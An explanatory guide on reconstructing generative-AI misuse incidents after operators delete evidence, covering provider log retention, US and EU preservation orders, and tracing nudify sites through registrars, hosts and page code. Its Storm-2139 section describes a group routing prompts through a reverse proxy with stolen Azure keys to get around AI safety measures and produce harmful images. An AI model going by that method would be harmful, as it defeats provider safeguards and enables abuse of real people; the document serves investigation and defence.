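# Reconstructing an AI misuse incident after the operator has deleted the evidence

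## What deletion removes and who still holds a copy

Digital forensics is the recovery and interpretation of traces left by computer use, done in a way that a court, regulator or internal inquiry can rely on. A recent branch deals with the misuse of generative AI, meaning models that produce text, pictures, sound or video on request. People have used such models to make sexual images of others without consent, clone voices for fraud and write phishing emails. The operator is the person or group behind the misuse, and may be one customer of a commercial chatbot or the owner of a website that sells fakes to thousands. Operators who notice attention from police, journalists or researchers often delete logs, pictures, accounts or whole sites. An investigator then has to work from the copies and records that the operator could not reach.

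### The GenNomis incident

On 10 March 2025 Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher who looks for databases left open by mistake, found one full of AI-generated pictures, nearly all of them sexually explicit and some potentially illegal. Fowler's *Thousands of AI & DeepFake Images Exposed on Nudify Service Data Breach* (2025) attributes the records to GenNomis, an image generator from the South Korean company AI-NOMIS, based on the names of the database and its files. Fowler counted 93,485 images and JSON (structured text) files, 47.8 gigabytes in all, with no password or encryption. The JSON files held users' prompts with links to the resulting images. The Register's *GenAI website goes dark after explicit fakes exposed* (2025) gives 93,485 as the number of images alone, so the exact number of pictures is uncertain.

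Fowler notified the company two days after the find. A folder named Face Swap had already vanished, so its removal cannot have been a response to the notice. After the notice, someone closed public access to the database but did not reply. Several days later, by Fowler's account, both companies' websites went offline and the database was gone. Wilkins reports in Futurism that the sites disappeared only hours after the magazine WIRED asked GenNomis for comment, and the Daily Dot, citing WIRED, also says the site vanished almost at once. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the press inquiry prompted the shutdown. Fowler's report expressly alleges no wrongdoing by the company.

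A fair amount of evidence survived. Fowler had taken a limited number of screenshots but had not copied the data, and could describe how the service stored each request beside its result. The Register found a copy of the site in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, with its advertising text and face-replacement feature intact. The Register also identified the storage as a "bucket" rented from Amazon Web Services, so Amazon had a record of the customer renting it.

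Fowler could not establish whether GenNomis or a contractor ran the database, how long it had been open, or who else had accessed it. Fowler wrote that only an internal forensic audit could identify any other access, but the company said nothing, so outsiders have no audit to consult. Fowler also saw no user data, so the published account does not connect any picture to a customer.

More evidence has survived from other services. Have I Been Pwned's *Muah.AI Data Breach*, an entry on a website that catalogues leaks, records 1.9 million email addresses exposed in September 2024, along with the prompts their owners had written. The site's *My Lovely AI Data Breach* covers an April 2026 leak affecting more than 100,000 users, which included prompts, image links and a small number of Discord and X usernames. But ExpressVPN's *Popular AI Generator Exposed Over One Million Images* describes a case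 similar to GenNomis. The website and apps of a generator named MagicEdit disappeared between the notice and the publication, and it was again unclear who had managed the database. This time the company replied and promised an investigation.

### Prompts, outputs, logs, weights and hashes

A prompt is the request a user gives a model, usually in words and sometimes with a photograph attached. The output is what the model returns. The software around a model often adds instructions to the user's words before passing them on, so the model may receive different text from what the user typed.

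A log is a record that software writes as events happen. One line might give the time, the account, the model and the length of the request. Some systems also keep the full prompt and output.

Model weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set by training and determine how the model responds. Ordinary use does not change them, so a seized model file contains no list of its owner's prompts, and a record of a particular request exists only if other software saved one. Much of the evidence disappears before an operator tries to delete it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence in an AI system by how fast it decays. The graphics chip's working memory is lost first, within a request or between two requests. The full text presented to the model usually disappears with the request unless the serving software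 saves it. Logs, if enabled, last longer, and weights and training data last longest.

A hash is a short code computed from the contents of a file. The same contents always give the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one, so two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, names each part of a model by its hash and keeps a list of the parts. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) shows that this lets an examiner establish exactly which model was on the disk. A hash can confirm that a copy from elsewhere matches a deleted file, but it cannot restore the file. It also cannot identify near-copies, such as a picture that looks the same after a social network has compressed it, because their hashes differ.

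### Where the records lie in three set-ups

What an operator can erase depends mostly on whose computers ran the model. In the simplest arrangement, the operator has an account with an AI provider, a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells or gives access to it. The provider receives the prompt and returns the output. It typically keeps usage and billing records and may also keep the text for a limited time, which determines how quickly police must act. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, a catalogue of the traces that AI systems produce, note that these records may be the only evidence available when investigators cannot reach the model. The operator's own computer holds a second set of records. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025) examined cache files, chat logs and the traces that Windows keeps of the programs it has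 run.

A wrapper service is a site, app or chat bot that passes users' requests to its own model or a provider's. GenNomis was this general type of service, whatever model it used. The operator holds the customer list, the prompts and the pictures, and can delete them quickly. If the wrapper sends requests to an AI provider, the provider usually sees only the wrapper's account, not its customers, so an investigator needs both sets of logs to trace a picture back to a customer. Configuration files can link the two, because they often contain the keys that identify the wrapper to outside companies.

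The operator's deletion does not remove the records that outside companies such as the host, the domain registrar and the payment firm keep for themselves. Cole's *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* (2026) reports research that placed Cloudflare, Google and Proton among the dominant infrastructure providers to sites dedicated to abusive content. Hosting records can also link services that present themselves as separate. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) reports 35 related domains on one dedicated server. Staeves and colleagues note that systems that track their visitors often share or sell the data, so a tracking firm may still have what the site has deleted.

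When an operator runs an open-weight model, one whose files anybody can download, on a machine at home, no company keeps a log of the requests. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (Guan, Arosemena and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a case in which images can't be traced through the logs of generation services. The evidence is instead on the operator's own disk, and how much is there depends on the program. Murtuza found that LM Studio, a desktop program with a chat window, saved whole conversations, while Ollama saved only the prompts typed at its command line. llama.cpp, a bare-bones program, left no prompts on disk in its interactive mode.

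| Set-up | Records | Who holds them | What the operator can delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account at an AI provider | Account details, usage log, billing | Provider, payment firm | Nothing directly |
| | Prompts and outputs | Provider, if it stores them | The visible history; the provider decides when its own copy goes |
| | App cache, local chat logs, system traces | Operator's device | Most of it, with some effort |
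| Wrapper service | Customer accounts, prompts, outputs, site logs | Operator, often on rented storage | All of it, apart from the host's backups |
| | Hosting contract, domain registration, payments | Host, registrar, payment firm | Nothing |
| | Requests passed to an AI provider | Provider, under the wrapper's account | Nothing directly |
| | Visitor tracking, archived pages, saved pictures | Tracking firms, web archives, customers | Nothing directly |
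| Open-weight model on own machine | Prompt history, outputs, program logs | Operator's device | All of it, though remnants may survive |
| | Model weights and their hashes | Operator's device; often a public repository too | Only the operator's own copy |
| | Prompts in working memory | Operator's device | Gone when the program closes |
| | Outputs posted or sent | Platforms, recipients | The original post, not other people's copies |

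Real cases mix these arrangements. A wrapper may run an open-weight model on rented machines, which leaves a hosting contract but no provider logs. Staeves and colleagues observe that dividing the work among several companies changes where the records are held but not which records are created, and that their location determines which jurisdiction and legal process apply.

### Deleting a file, an account or a service

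Deleting a file affects only one copy. On many disks, the system marks the space as free, and the contents stay until something else overwrites them, though modern solid-state drives tend to clear them sooner. Programs often leave data behind too. According to Murtuza, LM Studio leaves remnants of a model's folder when a user removes the model through the program's own menus. Messages deleted from the small databases that many chat programs use can also remain in the databases' unused pages. These traces are of little help with rented storage such as the GenNomis bucket, where the investigator has no disk to examine and depends on whatever the host kept.

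An operator who deletes an account is instructing another company to erase data. The operator loses access, often at once, but the company erases its copies on its own schedule and may have to keep invoices for tax purposes. Pictures the operator has already downloaded or posted stay where they are. Deletion can also create evidence. Staeves and colleagues mention deletion logs, backup expiry records and certificates of destruction, but leave the analysis of these to future work. The date on a deletion log may show when an operator became alarmed, even if the deleted contents can't be recovered.

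Taking a service offline makes its public address stop responding but may leave the server behind it untouched. The operator may not be the one who took it offline. In September 2026, *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026) announced that the office had seized the domains of a dozen deepfake sites under a court order. Seizing a domain gives prosecutors control of the address but does not by itself give them the files. The deepfake site MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025 with a notice, reproduced by Michigan Public (2025), attributing the closure to a service provider's withdrawal and a loss of data. An investigator has reason to treat such a notice as a claim by an interested party, since an operator with a full backup could have posted the same words.

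### Five questions

Once the surviving records are in hand, the investigator has to connect a particular picture, recording or text to a person. That takes five separate answers:

1. Is the item synthetic, that is, did a model make or alter it?
2. Which model made it?
3. Which service ran the model?
4. Which account asked for it?
5. Who was at the keyboard?

Attribution means naming the source of an item, but the term is ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether that source is a model, service, account or person. Guan and colleagues point out that when a detector, a program that sorts real images from generated ones, labels an image AI-generated, the label does not show who made the image, when, why or with which tool.

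Suppose that a forged photograph of a headteacher taking cash is circulating. An examiner concludes from a detector's result and a badly rendered shadow that the picture is synthetic. Its model fingerprint, an unintended statistical pattern in a generator's outputs, matches a well-known open-weight model, but anybody can download that model and dozens of websites run it. A payment record then leads to one of those websites, whose database links the prompt to an account in the name of a Mrs Hale. She shares a laptop with her son and a lodger, and all three know the password, so the police still do not know who typed the prompt, even though every finding is correct.

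Someone other than the owner may have used an account, whether through a shared laptop or stolen credentials. Krebs on Security (2024) describes criminals who resold sexualised chat services running on stolen cloud credentials. In such a case, the provider's records are accurate, but they lead to a victim's account.

In the GenNomis case, the evidence is strongest at the level of the service, because the file names are consistent with the site's features, although the manager of the database remains unidentified. Fowler's report does not identify a model or any accounts. A picture's presence in the generator's storage also does not show that it is synthetic, because according to The Register the files included ordinary photographs of women, presumably uploaded for face-swapping.

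The questions also differ in difficulty. Staeves and colleagues judge that established techniques can handle the records of a user's interactions with an AI system, but that deepfake detection still needs new ones. They advise investigators to begin with conventional records and to examine the model itself only as a last resort. Investigators may therefore identify an account long before anyone can tell which model it used. In the Muah.AI leak, the email addresses came with the prompts, so an investigator could start with those addresses without testing any images.

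## Securing the AI provider's records before they expire

An investigator can use the email addresses in the Muah.AI leak to identify which customers to ask about. The investigator usually needs the AI provider's records to learn what a customer of a commercial model requested, but providers often erase the text of requests after about a month. The first legal step is therefore to stop the erasure, and the second is to ask for the contents.

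### What providers log and for how long

In its report on government requests for the second half of 2025, OpenAI divides its records into content and non-content data. Content is the text or files that a customer put into the service or got out of it. Non-content data includes the customer's name, email address, payment information and transaction history. Online services also commonly log the time and network address of each connection. Safety systems may use a classifier, a program that sorts text or pictures into categories, to score requests for signs of misuse, and the provider can keep the score after erasing the text.

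Companies that build on a model usually reach it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. By default, OpenAI logs API prompts, responses and classifier results to look for abuse. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reproduces OpenAI's promise to remove deleted ChatGPT data within 30 days. Anthropic sets the same limit for conversations that business customers delete. The table lists the main retention periods.

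| Record | Provider | Kept for | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted ChatGPT data | OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Longer for legal duties, fraud and abuse, security, financial records |
| Temporary ChatGPT chats | OpenAI | Up to 30 days, for safety | Becomes an ordinary chat if the user saves it |
| API prompts and responses | OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law or protection from harm requires it; none for approved no-retention customers |
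| Deleted chats in business products | Anthropic | Up to 30 days on its servers | Longer if flagged |
| Chats flagged as policy violations | Anthropic | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 | Anthropic reserves a further right to keep chats |
| Prompts and outputs of the most capable models | Anthropic | 30 days, even for no-retention customers | Longer if flagged or legally required |

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Azure also keeps records for up to 30 days, but stores nothing for customers approved for modified monitoring, according to a Microsoft employee's answer on the company's help forum (Singh, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*).

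"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so an investigator cannot count on any text surviving that long. The period starts at deletion for a deleted chat but at the request for an API log. An operator who has used the API for six months and deleted nothing may therefore have only the last month's prompts on OpenAI's servers.

Investigators have about a month to secure the records if the operator's wording got past the classifier, and much longer if the classifier flagged it. After two years, Anthropic may hold only a classifier score, which shows that the classifier reacted to something in the session but not what the customer wrote. The classifier may also have been wrong.

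Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store their prompts and outputs after answering. An investigator may find the customer's name and billing records for such an account, but no text. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* (2026), in force since 9 June 2026, narrows this gap by keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform that offers them. A log that staff cannot alter records when they open that data, which also helps show later who handled it.

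Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes an OpenAI system that looks for misuse across related requests and sends the company a narrow safety signal while keeping zero retention in place. For a zero-retention customer, OpenAI could perhaps confirm that it had received a warning, but police would have to look for the text itself on the customer's own systems. OpenAI does keep images flagged as suspected child sexual abuse material for review and reporting, even for these customers, because US law requires it to report them.

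OpenAI also keeps administrative audit logs of changes to an organisation's users, projects and access keys, and zero retention does not affect them. It keeps enterprise customers' compliance logs for 30 days and tells customers who want them for longer to download them continuously, so a company whose employee misused an account may have its own copy.

### Preservation first, then disclosure

In the United States, the usual first step is a preservation request under section 2703(f) of Title 18 of the US Code, part of the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Any government agency can send one without a judge's approval. The provider must then keep its existing records for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency renews the request. The request does not require the provider to record anything new or to give the agency the records.

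OpenAI (2025) applies these periods in its policy on government requests, which took effect on 1 January 2026, and warns that its records may not last without a request. Suppose an operator deletes a set of ChatGPT conversations on 1 March and the police learn of it on 20 March. The conversations may be gone by 31 March. If the police send a request on 20 March, OpenAI keeps whatever is left until 18 June, and a renewal extends that to 16 September. For the operator's API traffic, the same request may preserve nothing older than about 18 February, because earlier prompts will have expired unless OpenAI had a reason to keep them.

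The agency then has up to six months to obtain the right legal document for the records it wants:

1. A subpoena, which a prosecutor can usually obtain without a judge's approval, is enough for basic subscriber data: name, address, connection times, network addresses and means of payment.
2. A court order under section 2703(d) reaches other non-content records, such as detailed usage logs. The agency must show a judge specific facts that make the records relevant to an investigation.
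3. A search warrant reaches prompts and outputs. A judge issues it on probable cause, a higher standard.

OpenAI releases non-content data on a subpoena, court order or warrant, and content only on a warrant or its equivalent. The request must identify the account unambiguously and state the period it covers, and OpenAI hands over only the data the request specifies. If the date range is too narrow, investigators can therefore miss evidence that a preservation request had saved. In an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, OpenAI may disclose data without a subpoena, court order or warrant, but the agency must explain why there is no time to get one.

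A preservation request can also alert the operator. OpenAI tells users about a government demand before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids this or an exceptional circumstance applies, and it may also tell them about a preservation request. The operator can then delete evidence outside OpenAI's control. Prosecutors can ask a court to forbid such notice, and they have good reason to resolve this before sending the first letter.

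All of this assumes that the 1986 act covers AI providers, which is still disputed. The act applies to services that carry electronic communications and to services that store or process data for the public. Stanford CIS (2026), a law centre, discusses Salgado and Pell's argument that AI companies are at least the second kind. It adds that US courts have for over 20 years treated a person's visit to a website as an electronic communication, even though the person is communicating only with a computer. If the act did not cover AI companies, they could legally ignore a 2703(f) request.

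Whether the Constitution requires police to get a warrant for stored chatbot conversations is also unsettled. The law firm Perkins Coie reports that a panel thought they generally need one, based on two Supreme Court decisions, *Riley v. California* (2014) on searching phones and *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) on location records. OpenAI already requires a warrant for content, so the question matters most with providers that do not.

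### Requests in and from Europe

OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company. Irish police need an order authorised by a judge to obtain its records. Agencies from other countries generally have to use mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to obtain the evidence, although OpenAI says it may answer some foreign orders directly. Mutual legal assistance often takes months, far longer than a 30-day log lasts, so an early preservation request matters even more in cross-border cases.

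The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, offers a faster route. An authority in one member state can send an order straight to a provider's establishment or legal representative in another, though Denmark does not take part. A European Preservation Order requires the provider to keep data for 60 days, which the authority can extend by 30. A European Production Order requires the provider to hand data over within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. A prosecutor can issue a preservation order, or a production order for subscriber data. Production orders for content need a judge or court, and are available only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years and for certain listed crimes, including some committed online. Providers that fail to comply face fines of up to 2 per cent of worldwide turnover.

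It is unclear whether the regulation covers chatbots. Besides telecoms and domain services, it covers online services that let users communicate with each other and services for which storing users' data is a defining component. A chatbot that saves every conversation arguably fits the last category, but an API that discards text after a month fits it less well. Until a court decides, prosecutors have reason to prepare a mutual assistance request in parallel.

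### Victims and civil litigants

A person whose face appears in a fake cannot use these instruments, because OpenAI's request policy covers only government agencies and section 2703(f) does not help private parties. A victim can ask the provider in writing to keep the records, but the letter has no statutory force. For most victims, the quickest effective step is to report the matter to the police and ask them to immediately send a preservation request that includes the account name, web address or file identifying the source.

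The other route is a civil lawsuit. A claimant who does not know the operator's name can sue a "John Doe" and ask the court for early discovery, meaning permission to demand evidence before the parties hold their usual planning conference. Justia's *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-10* reproduces a 2017 order under which Microsoft had to show that the defendants were real people or organizations it could sue in federal court, that it had already tried and failed to identify them, that its claims would probably survive a motion to dismiss, and that a subpoena to AT&T was reasonably likely to reveal who they were. Another 2017 order, from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, let Microsoft subpoena several companies for the same purpose.

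If the 1986 act covers AI providers, it generally bars them from giving a private litigant the text of someone's conversations without that person's consent. A victim could then obtain a name and a payment record, but not the prompt unless the operator produces it in the lawsuit.

### Warrants for chatbot users' data

In October 2025 a court in Maine unsealed a federal search warrant asking OpenAI for user data, the first known warrant of its kind according to Brewster's *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (2025). US Homeland Security agents were trying to identify the administrator of a child exploitation site on the dark web. The suspect had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT. The case is *U.S. v. Hoehner*, according to Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025).

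Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* calls the warrant a reverse search because it started from prompts and sought the person who wrote them, whereas an ordinary warrant starts from an account. A reverse search works only if the provider still has the text and can search it, which the 30-day limits make unlikely for old API requests. The wording must also be distinctive, since a common question would match many innocent users. Agents have since arrested a suspect, but the arrest alone does not show that OpenAI's response identified them.

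*Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) cautions that similar warrants may exist beyond the known ones, because some may still be sealed. OpenAI's figures support this caution, since it reported 75 content requests and 10 emergency requests from governments in the second half of 2025, and the public has heard of very few of them.

### When a dispute suspends deletion

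A court can also stop a provider's routine deletion for reasons unrelated to a misuse inquiry. On 13 May 2025, in the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, because the newspaper wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. For months, OpenAI kept chats that users believed they had erased. The order did not cover enterprise and education customers or those with zero retention. OpenAI called the demand sweeping and unnecessary, and said that it stored the data separately and that only a small legal and security team could access it.

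OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an order that the judge approved in October. OpenAI could then return to its usual deletion schedule, but the logs it had already set aside stayed available for the lawsuit, along with those of some accounts that the news publishers had singled out. In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order that OpenAI give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats. Identifying details are removed from these chats, so the sample is of little use for tracing an operator.

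A chat deleted in the summer of 2025 may have survived well beyond 30 days in data held for litigation. The police would still need a warrant, and would have to ask specifically about that data, because a search of live accounts would miss it.

Regulators have a similar power. On 8 January 2026 the European Commission ordered X, the social network, to keep all internal documents and data about its chatbot Grok until the end of 2026, after users had made sexualised images of real people with it. The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and opened a formal investigation later that month. Its order protects evidence about how the company designed and supervised the tool. Police who want a particular user's prompts still need to request them separately, and they would be unwise to rely on the order because it is temporary.

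### Penalties for destroying evidence

Letting a log expire on its normal schedule is not a crime. But under section 1519 of Title 18, anyone who knowingly destroys a record to obstruct a current or anticipated federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. An operator who wipes a server after a journalist's email could be guilty of this if prosecutors can prove the purpose was to obstruct an investigation. A deletion log showing that the wipe came minutes after the email would help prove it.

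The Commission can fine a platform up to 1 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching a retention order under the Digital Services Act.

Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic records it should have kept and the claimant cannot restore or replace them from another source. The judge may tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to that party, or even decide the case against it, but only after finding that it intended to deprive the other side of them. A claimant who finds the prompts at an AI provider therefore gains evidence but may lose the chance to have the other party sanctioned for deleting them.

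### Microsoft and Storm-2139

Microsoft's suit against a group it calls Storm-2139 shows how these records can be used after operators have begun deleting evidence. Microsoft alleges that the group sold access to image generators that ran on other people's accounts. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), users installed a program named de3u and typed in prompts, which it sent to a reverse proxy, a relay server that forwarded them to the Azure OpenAI Service with a stolen access key. Microsoft noticed the misuse in late July 2024, cancelled and replaced the stolen credentials, and sued ten unnamed people on 19 December. The court let Microsoft seize aitism.net, a domain that the relay network used.

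The deletions followed the seizure. The Hacker News' *AI for Harmful Content Creation* (2025) quotes a court filing in which Microsoft accuses the group of "attempting to delete" certain pages on Rentry, a web-publishing site, as well as de3u's code repository on GitHub and parts of the relay infrastructure. The Hacker News describes the repository as removed. It is unclear how much of the rest disappeared, and Microsoft does not mention the deletions in its amended complaint of February 2025.

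The group could not delete Microsoft's own logs. Every request passed through Microsoft's servers with an access key and the identifier of the customer's Azure resource, and the company stored prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. Microsoft alleges, based on this kind of evidence, that the group generated thousands of harmful images. The logs from July would normally have expired long before the December filing, so the company presumably saved what it needed in the summer. Even so, the logs covered only a limited period. The earliest dated act in the complaint is 26 July 2024, about when Microsoft noticed the misuse, although the GitHub account dates from November 2023. Microsoft expects discovery to show that the scheme began earlier.

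The relay made a second set of records. It fetched each finished image, saved it to a computer at an Amazon address in Virginia, and logged events and text prompts. Microsoft does not say whether it learned this by examining that computer or by reading the group's published code, so the complaint does not show that anyone recovered those files.

After seizing the domain, Microsoft redirected its communications to a sinkhole, a server that receives messages meant for the seized address, according to a company spokesperson quoted in CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. A sinkhole can show which machines are still trying to connect, but it cannot recover earlier messages. The spokesperson added that the court had also granted early discovery and the preservation of evidence at the places that hosted the infrastructure.

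In February 2025 Microsoft named four people, said to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It withheld the names of two others in the United States to avoid interfering with possible criminal inquiries. In its complaint, Microsoft attributed the identifications to "investigation and discovery" without specifying which record led to which name. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* partly explains them. After the court unsealed the papers, people in the group's chat channels speculated about who the defendants were. One post claimed that the member known as Fiz had leaked a first name in code published online, and another linked to a LinkedIn profile. Microsoft's lawyers also received emails from suspected members blaming others.

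Such tips come from anonymous people with reasons to shift the blame, and a first name that matches a LinkedIn profile proves little. They are more useful as leads to check against account and hosting records. Microsoft's strongest public evidence concerns the service and its accounts, tying aliases to particular code repositories, domains and keys. Microsoft has mostly not published the evidence linking aliases to people, and the complaint identifies several users only by an alias or a country of residence.

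### From an access key to an account

An access key, or API key, is a long secret code that a program sends with each request so the provider knows which customer to charge. Azure's keys are 52 random letters and digits. Programmers sometimes write a key directly into their code, so an investigator may find one in a malicious program, a leaked configuration file or the remains of a wrapper service, and occasionally in an image's metadata.

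The provider can trace the key to the customer resource it opens, and from there to the account, contact details and payment method. Investigators should send the key to the provider with a preservation request. They should not test it, because using somebody else's key may itself be unauthorised access. Cancelling the key stops the misuse but does not necessarily erase the key's history. OpenAI's audit logs record changes to keys even for customers whose prompts the company never stores, which can help show when a key was created.

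A match shows which account paid for the requests, but not who sent them. In the Storm-2139 case, the group had stolen the keys from Microsoft's own customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft does not know exactly how the group got every key, but notes that thieves run programs that search public code for keys and that other keys leak in data breaches. The customer's settings also determine what evidence survives. If the victim had arranged for Microsoft not to store prompts, the text of the thief's prompts would not be stored either.

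To help tell whether a thief or the account holder made the suspicious requests, the provider can check whether they came from the customer's usual network addresses, at its usual hours and for its usual models. A sudden run of image requests from an unfamiliar server points to theft, especially if the same server used keys belonging to several unrelated customers. The customer can say where it kept the key, and a search of public code may show when the key became public. None of this is conclusive, since a dishonest customer could route its own requests through a rented server and claim that its key was stolen.

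Even when theft is the likelier explanation, the account record is useful because the source address of the requests leads to the relay. That relay may have forwarded requests to several providers at once. Microsoft alleges that one defendant ran a version of the software built for Google's cloud, and that two others used versions that reached several AI companies. An investigator can therefore send preservation requests to each of those companies and to whoever rented out the relay.

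## Tracing a vanished service through its domains, hosts and payments

An investigator has to know which companies held the records before sending a preservation request. A "nudify" site, for example, is a wrapper service that turns ordinary photographs of real people into fake nude images. If one stopped responding last week, the investigator may have only its web address and a customer's card statement. But some traces of the owner's accounts with outside companies are public and remain after the site is gone.

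A study of working nudify sites for the publication Indicator shows which companies such services usually rely on. Lead author Lakatos reviewed 85 sites by hand and inspected their source code. Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery to 62 of them, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) covers 181 sites that together draw over 40 million visitors a month. The researchers found the sites through search engines and links in social media posts, and checked by hand that each could make sexualised pictures. In March 2026 they ran an automated survey of the sites' registration, address, certificate and page data, and 154 of the 181 responded. They then examined 28 busy sites in a browser, reading the terms of service and following the payment steps. They never bought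 anything, so they could usually identify the payment company but not who owned the account that received the money.

### Registration, old addresses and certificates

An operator buys a domain name from a registrar, which usually keeps the customer's name and billing details. A separate organisation, the registry, manages all names with a given ending, as Verisign does for .com. Anyone can look up a name in WHOIS, the public registration records, and find the registrar, the registration date and sometimes the owner. Owners often use a privacy service or give false details, and the institute found privacy protection on 144 of its 181 domains. For those, police can use WHOIS mainly to find out which registrar to ask.

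Commercial databases such as DomainTools keep old copies of WHOIS records. An owner who bought privacy protection in 2024 may therefore appear by name in a copy from 2022. But someone else can buy a domain after its registration lapses, so an investigator has to check that the record dates from the period of the misuse.

The domain name system (DNS) translates a domain name into an IP address, the number that identifies a server on the internet. A live lookup returns only the current address, and a closed site may have none. Some security firms record the answers they observe and sell access to this history, known as passive DNS. It might show that the nudify site pointed to one server from March to July and to another until it closed. The firm records an answer only when somebody's request passes one of its sensors, so the site may have used each server for longer than the dates show, and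 the history may omit a rarely visited address altogether.

Public logs of website certificates fill some of these gaps. A site needs a certificate, a small signed file, to offer encrypted connections. A certificate authority issues it after checking that the applicant controls the domain. The makers of the main browsers expect authorities to enter each certificate in public logs, which anyone can search for free and the site's owner can't edit. Each entry gives the certificate's dates and the domain names it covers, so it may reveal a payment page or an administrator's login page that no search engine listed.

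A certificate rarely identifies the person behind a site. Google Trust Services and Let's Encrypt had issued the certificates of 88 per cent of the institute's sites, and both issue them automatically with hardly any identity check. When one certificate covers several domains, the same person often controls them all, but some hosting companies put unrelated customers on a single certificate.

### Hosts and shared addresses

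An IP address in a DNS history can be traced to the company that rents it out. An ordinary hosting company has the customer's account, payment and login records, and may still have the server's disk or a backup. But the address often belongs to a content-delivery network, which keeps copies of a site's pages on its own machines and stands between visitors and the real server. Cloudflare did this for 104 of the institute's 181 sites, while Vercel, which hosts and delivers web pages, served 28.

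Public records usually let an investigator trace a Cloudflare customer only as far as Cloudflare. Cloudflare has to know the address of the server behind the site, so police can obtain that address through legal process and then approach the host. An investigator without such powers can look in the DNS history for an address from before the site joined Cloudflare.

Unrelated sites can share an IP address, because hosting companies put thousands of customers on one server and content-delivery networks serve many sites from the same few addresses. The institute found ten domains at a single Vercel address, but this is weak evidence of a common owner because Vercel directs many of its customers' sites to the same addresses. The evidence is stronger for another group of nine domains, which shared both an address and an identical favicon, the small icon in a browser tab. A shared address on a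 dedicated server, which one customer rents whole, is stronger evidence still, unless that customer resells space to others.

### Traces in the page code

Some connections between sites appear only in their code, which an investigator can read from a saved copy of the page. The institute identified at least 12 groups of related domains by comparing the hashes of their favicons, and found another five matches through contact email addresses. Identical favicons show that two sites used the same file. One operator may have run both, but somebody could also have copied the first site or bought the same template.

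The institute found Google Tag Manager, which lets an owner add visitor statistics and advertising code to a page, on 93 sites. Each installation has its own identifier, and two sites with the same identifier probably report to the same account. Using the tool is not in itself evidence of common ownership, because millions of honest sites use it. A cloned page may also still contain the original owner's identifier, which can make the victim of copying look like an operator. Google's records of who opened the account and which sites its owner set up can help show whether this happened.

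A Google sign-in button is better evidence because its identifier generally won't work if someone copies it to another domain. The developer has to register with Google and list the web addresses that will offer the button. Google can therefore connect the site to a developer's account and to the customers who signed in. If the developer used an outside sign-in service, the registration may lead to that service first.

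### Apps and advertisements

A phone app leaves another record with Apple or Google, which identify and pay developers. The institute readily found nudify apps when it searched both app stores in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer returned them. Removing a listing does not by itself erase the developer's account.

Meta's Ad Library, a public archive of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, can also outlast a site. The institute found more than 600 identical advertisements promoting nudify tools to UK users between April and July 2025. The library shows which page ran an advertisement, and Meta has the account that paid for it. That account may belong to a promoter rather than the operator, since many nudify sites pay promoters commission for bringing in customers. One site claimed to have paid out over $2.6 million in commission, at up to 40 per cent of the revenue.

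| Record | What anyone can see | What police can ask the company for |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | Registrar, dates, occasionally the owner | Customer's name, billing details, logins |
| DNS history | Past addresses, through free or paid databases | Little more |
| Certificate logs | Domain names and dates | Account that requested the certificate, if any |
| Host or delivery network | Usually the company's name | Customer account, payments, address of the real server, any backup |
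| Google sign-in | Identifier in the page code | Developer's account and customers' accounts |
| Analytics tag | Identifier in the page code | Account holder and login records |
| App store or advertising account | The listing or advertisement, if an archive kept it | Developer's or advertiser's identity and payments |

### How Bellingcat linked ClothOff to other sites

In early 2024, Bellingcat examined ClothOff, then one of the best-known nudify sites, together with Nudify, Undress and DrawNudes. Each brand used several domains with different endings. Bellingcat listed the domains with DomainTools, visited each one and found that their layouts were very similar. Some Undress addresses redirected visitors to ClothOff, and one Nudify address displayed an Undress banner.

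Company names and payment pages suggested links between the brands. ClothOff's pages listed the Estonian company BS Europe, DrawNudes listed GG Technology, and Undress and Nudify listed Itai Tech. However, older copies of at least three ClothOff sites in Google's cache listed Itai Tech. The payment pages shared a template, and three of the four listed the same company in the United Arab Emirates.

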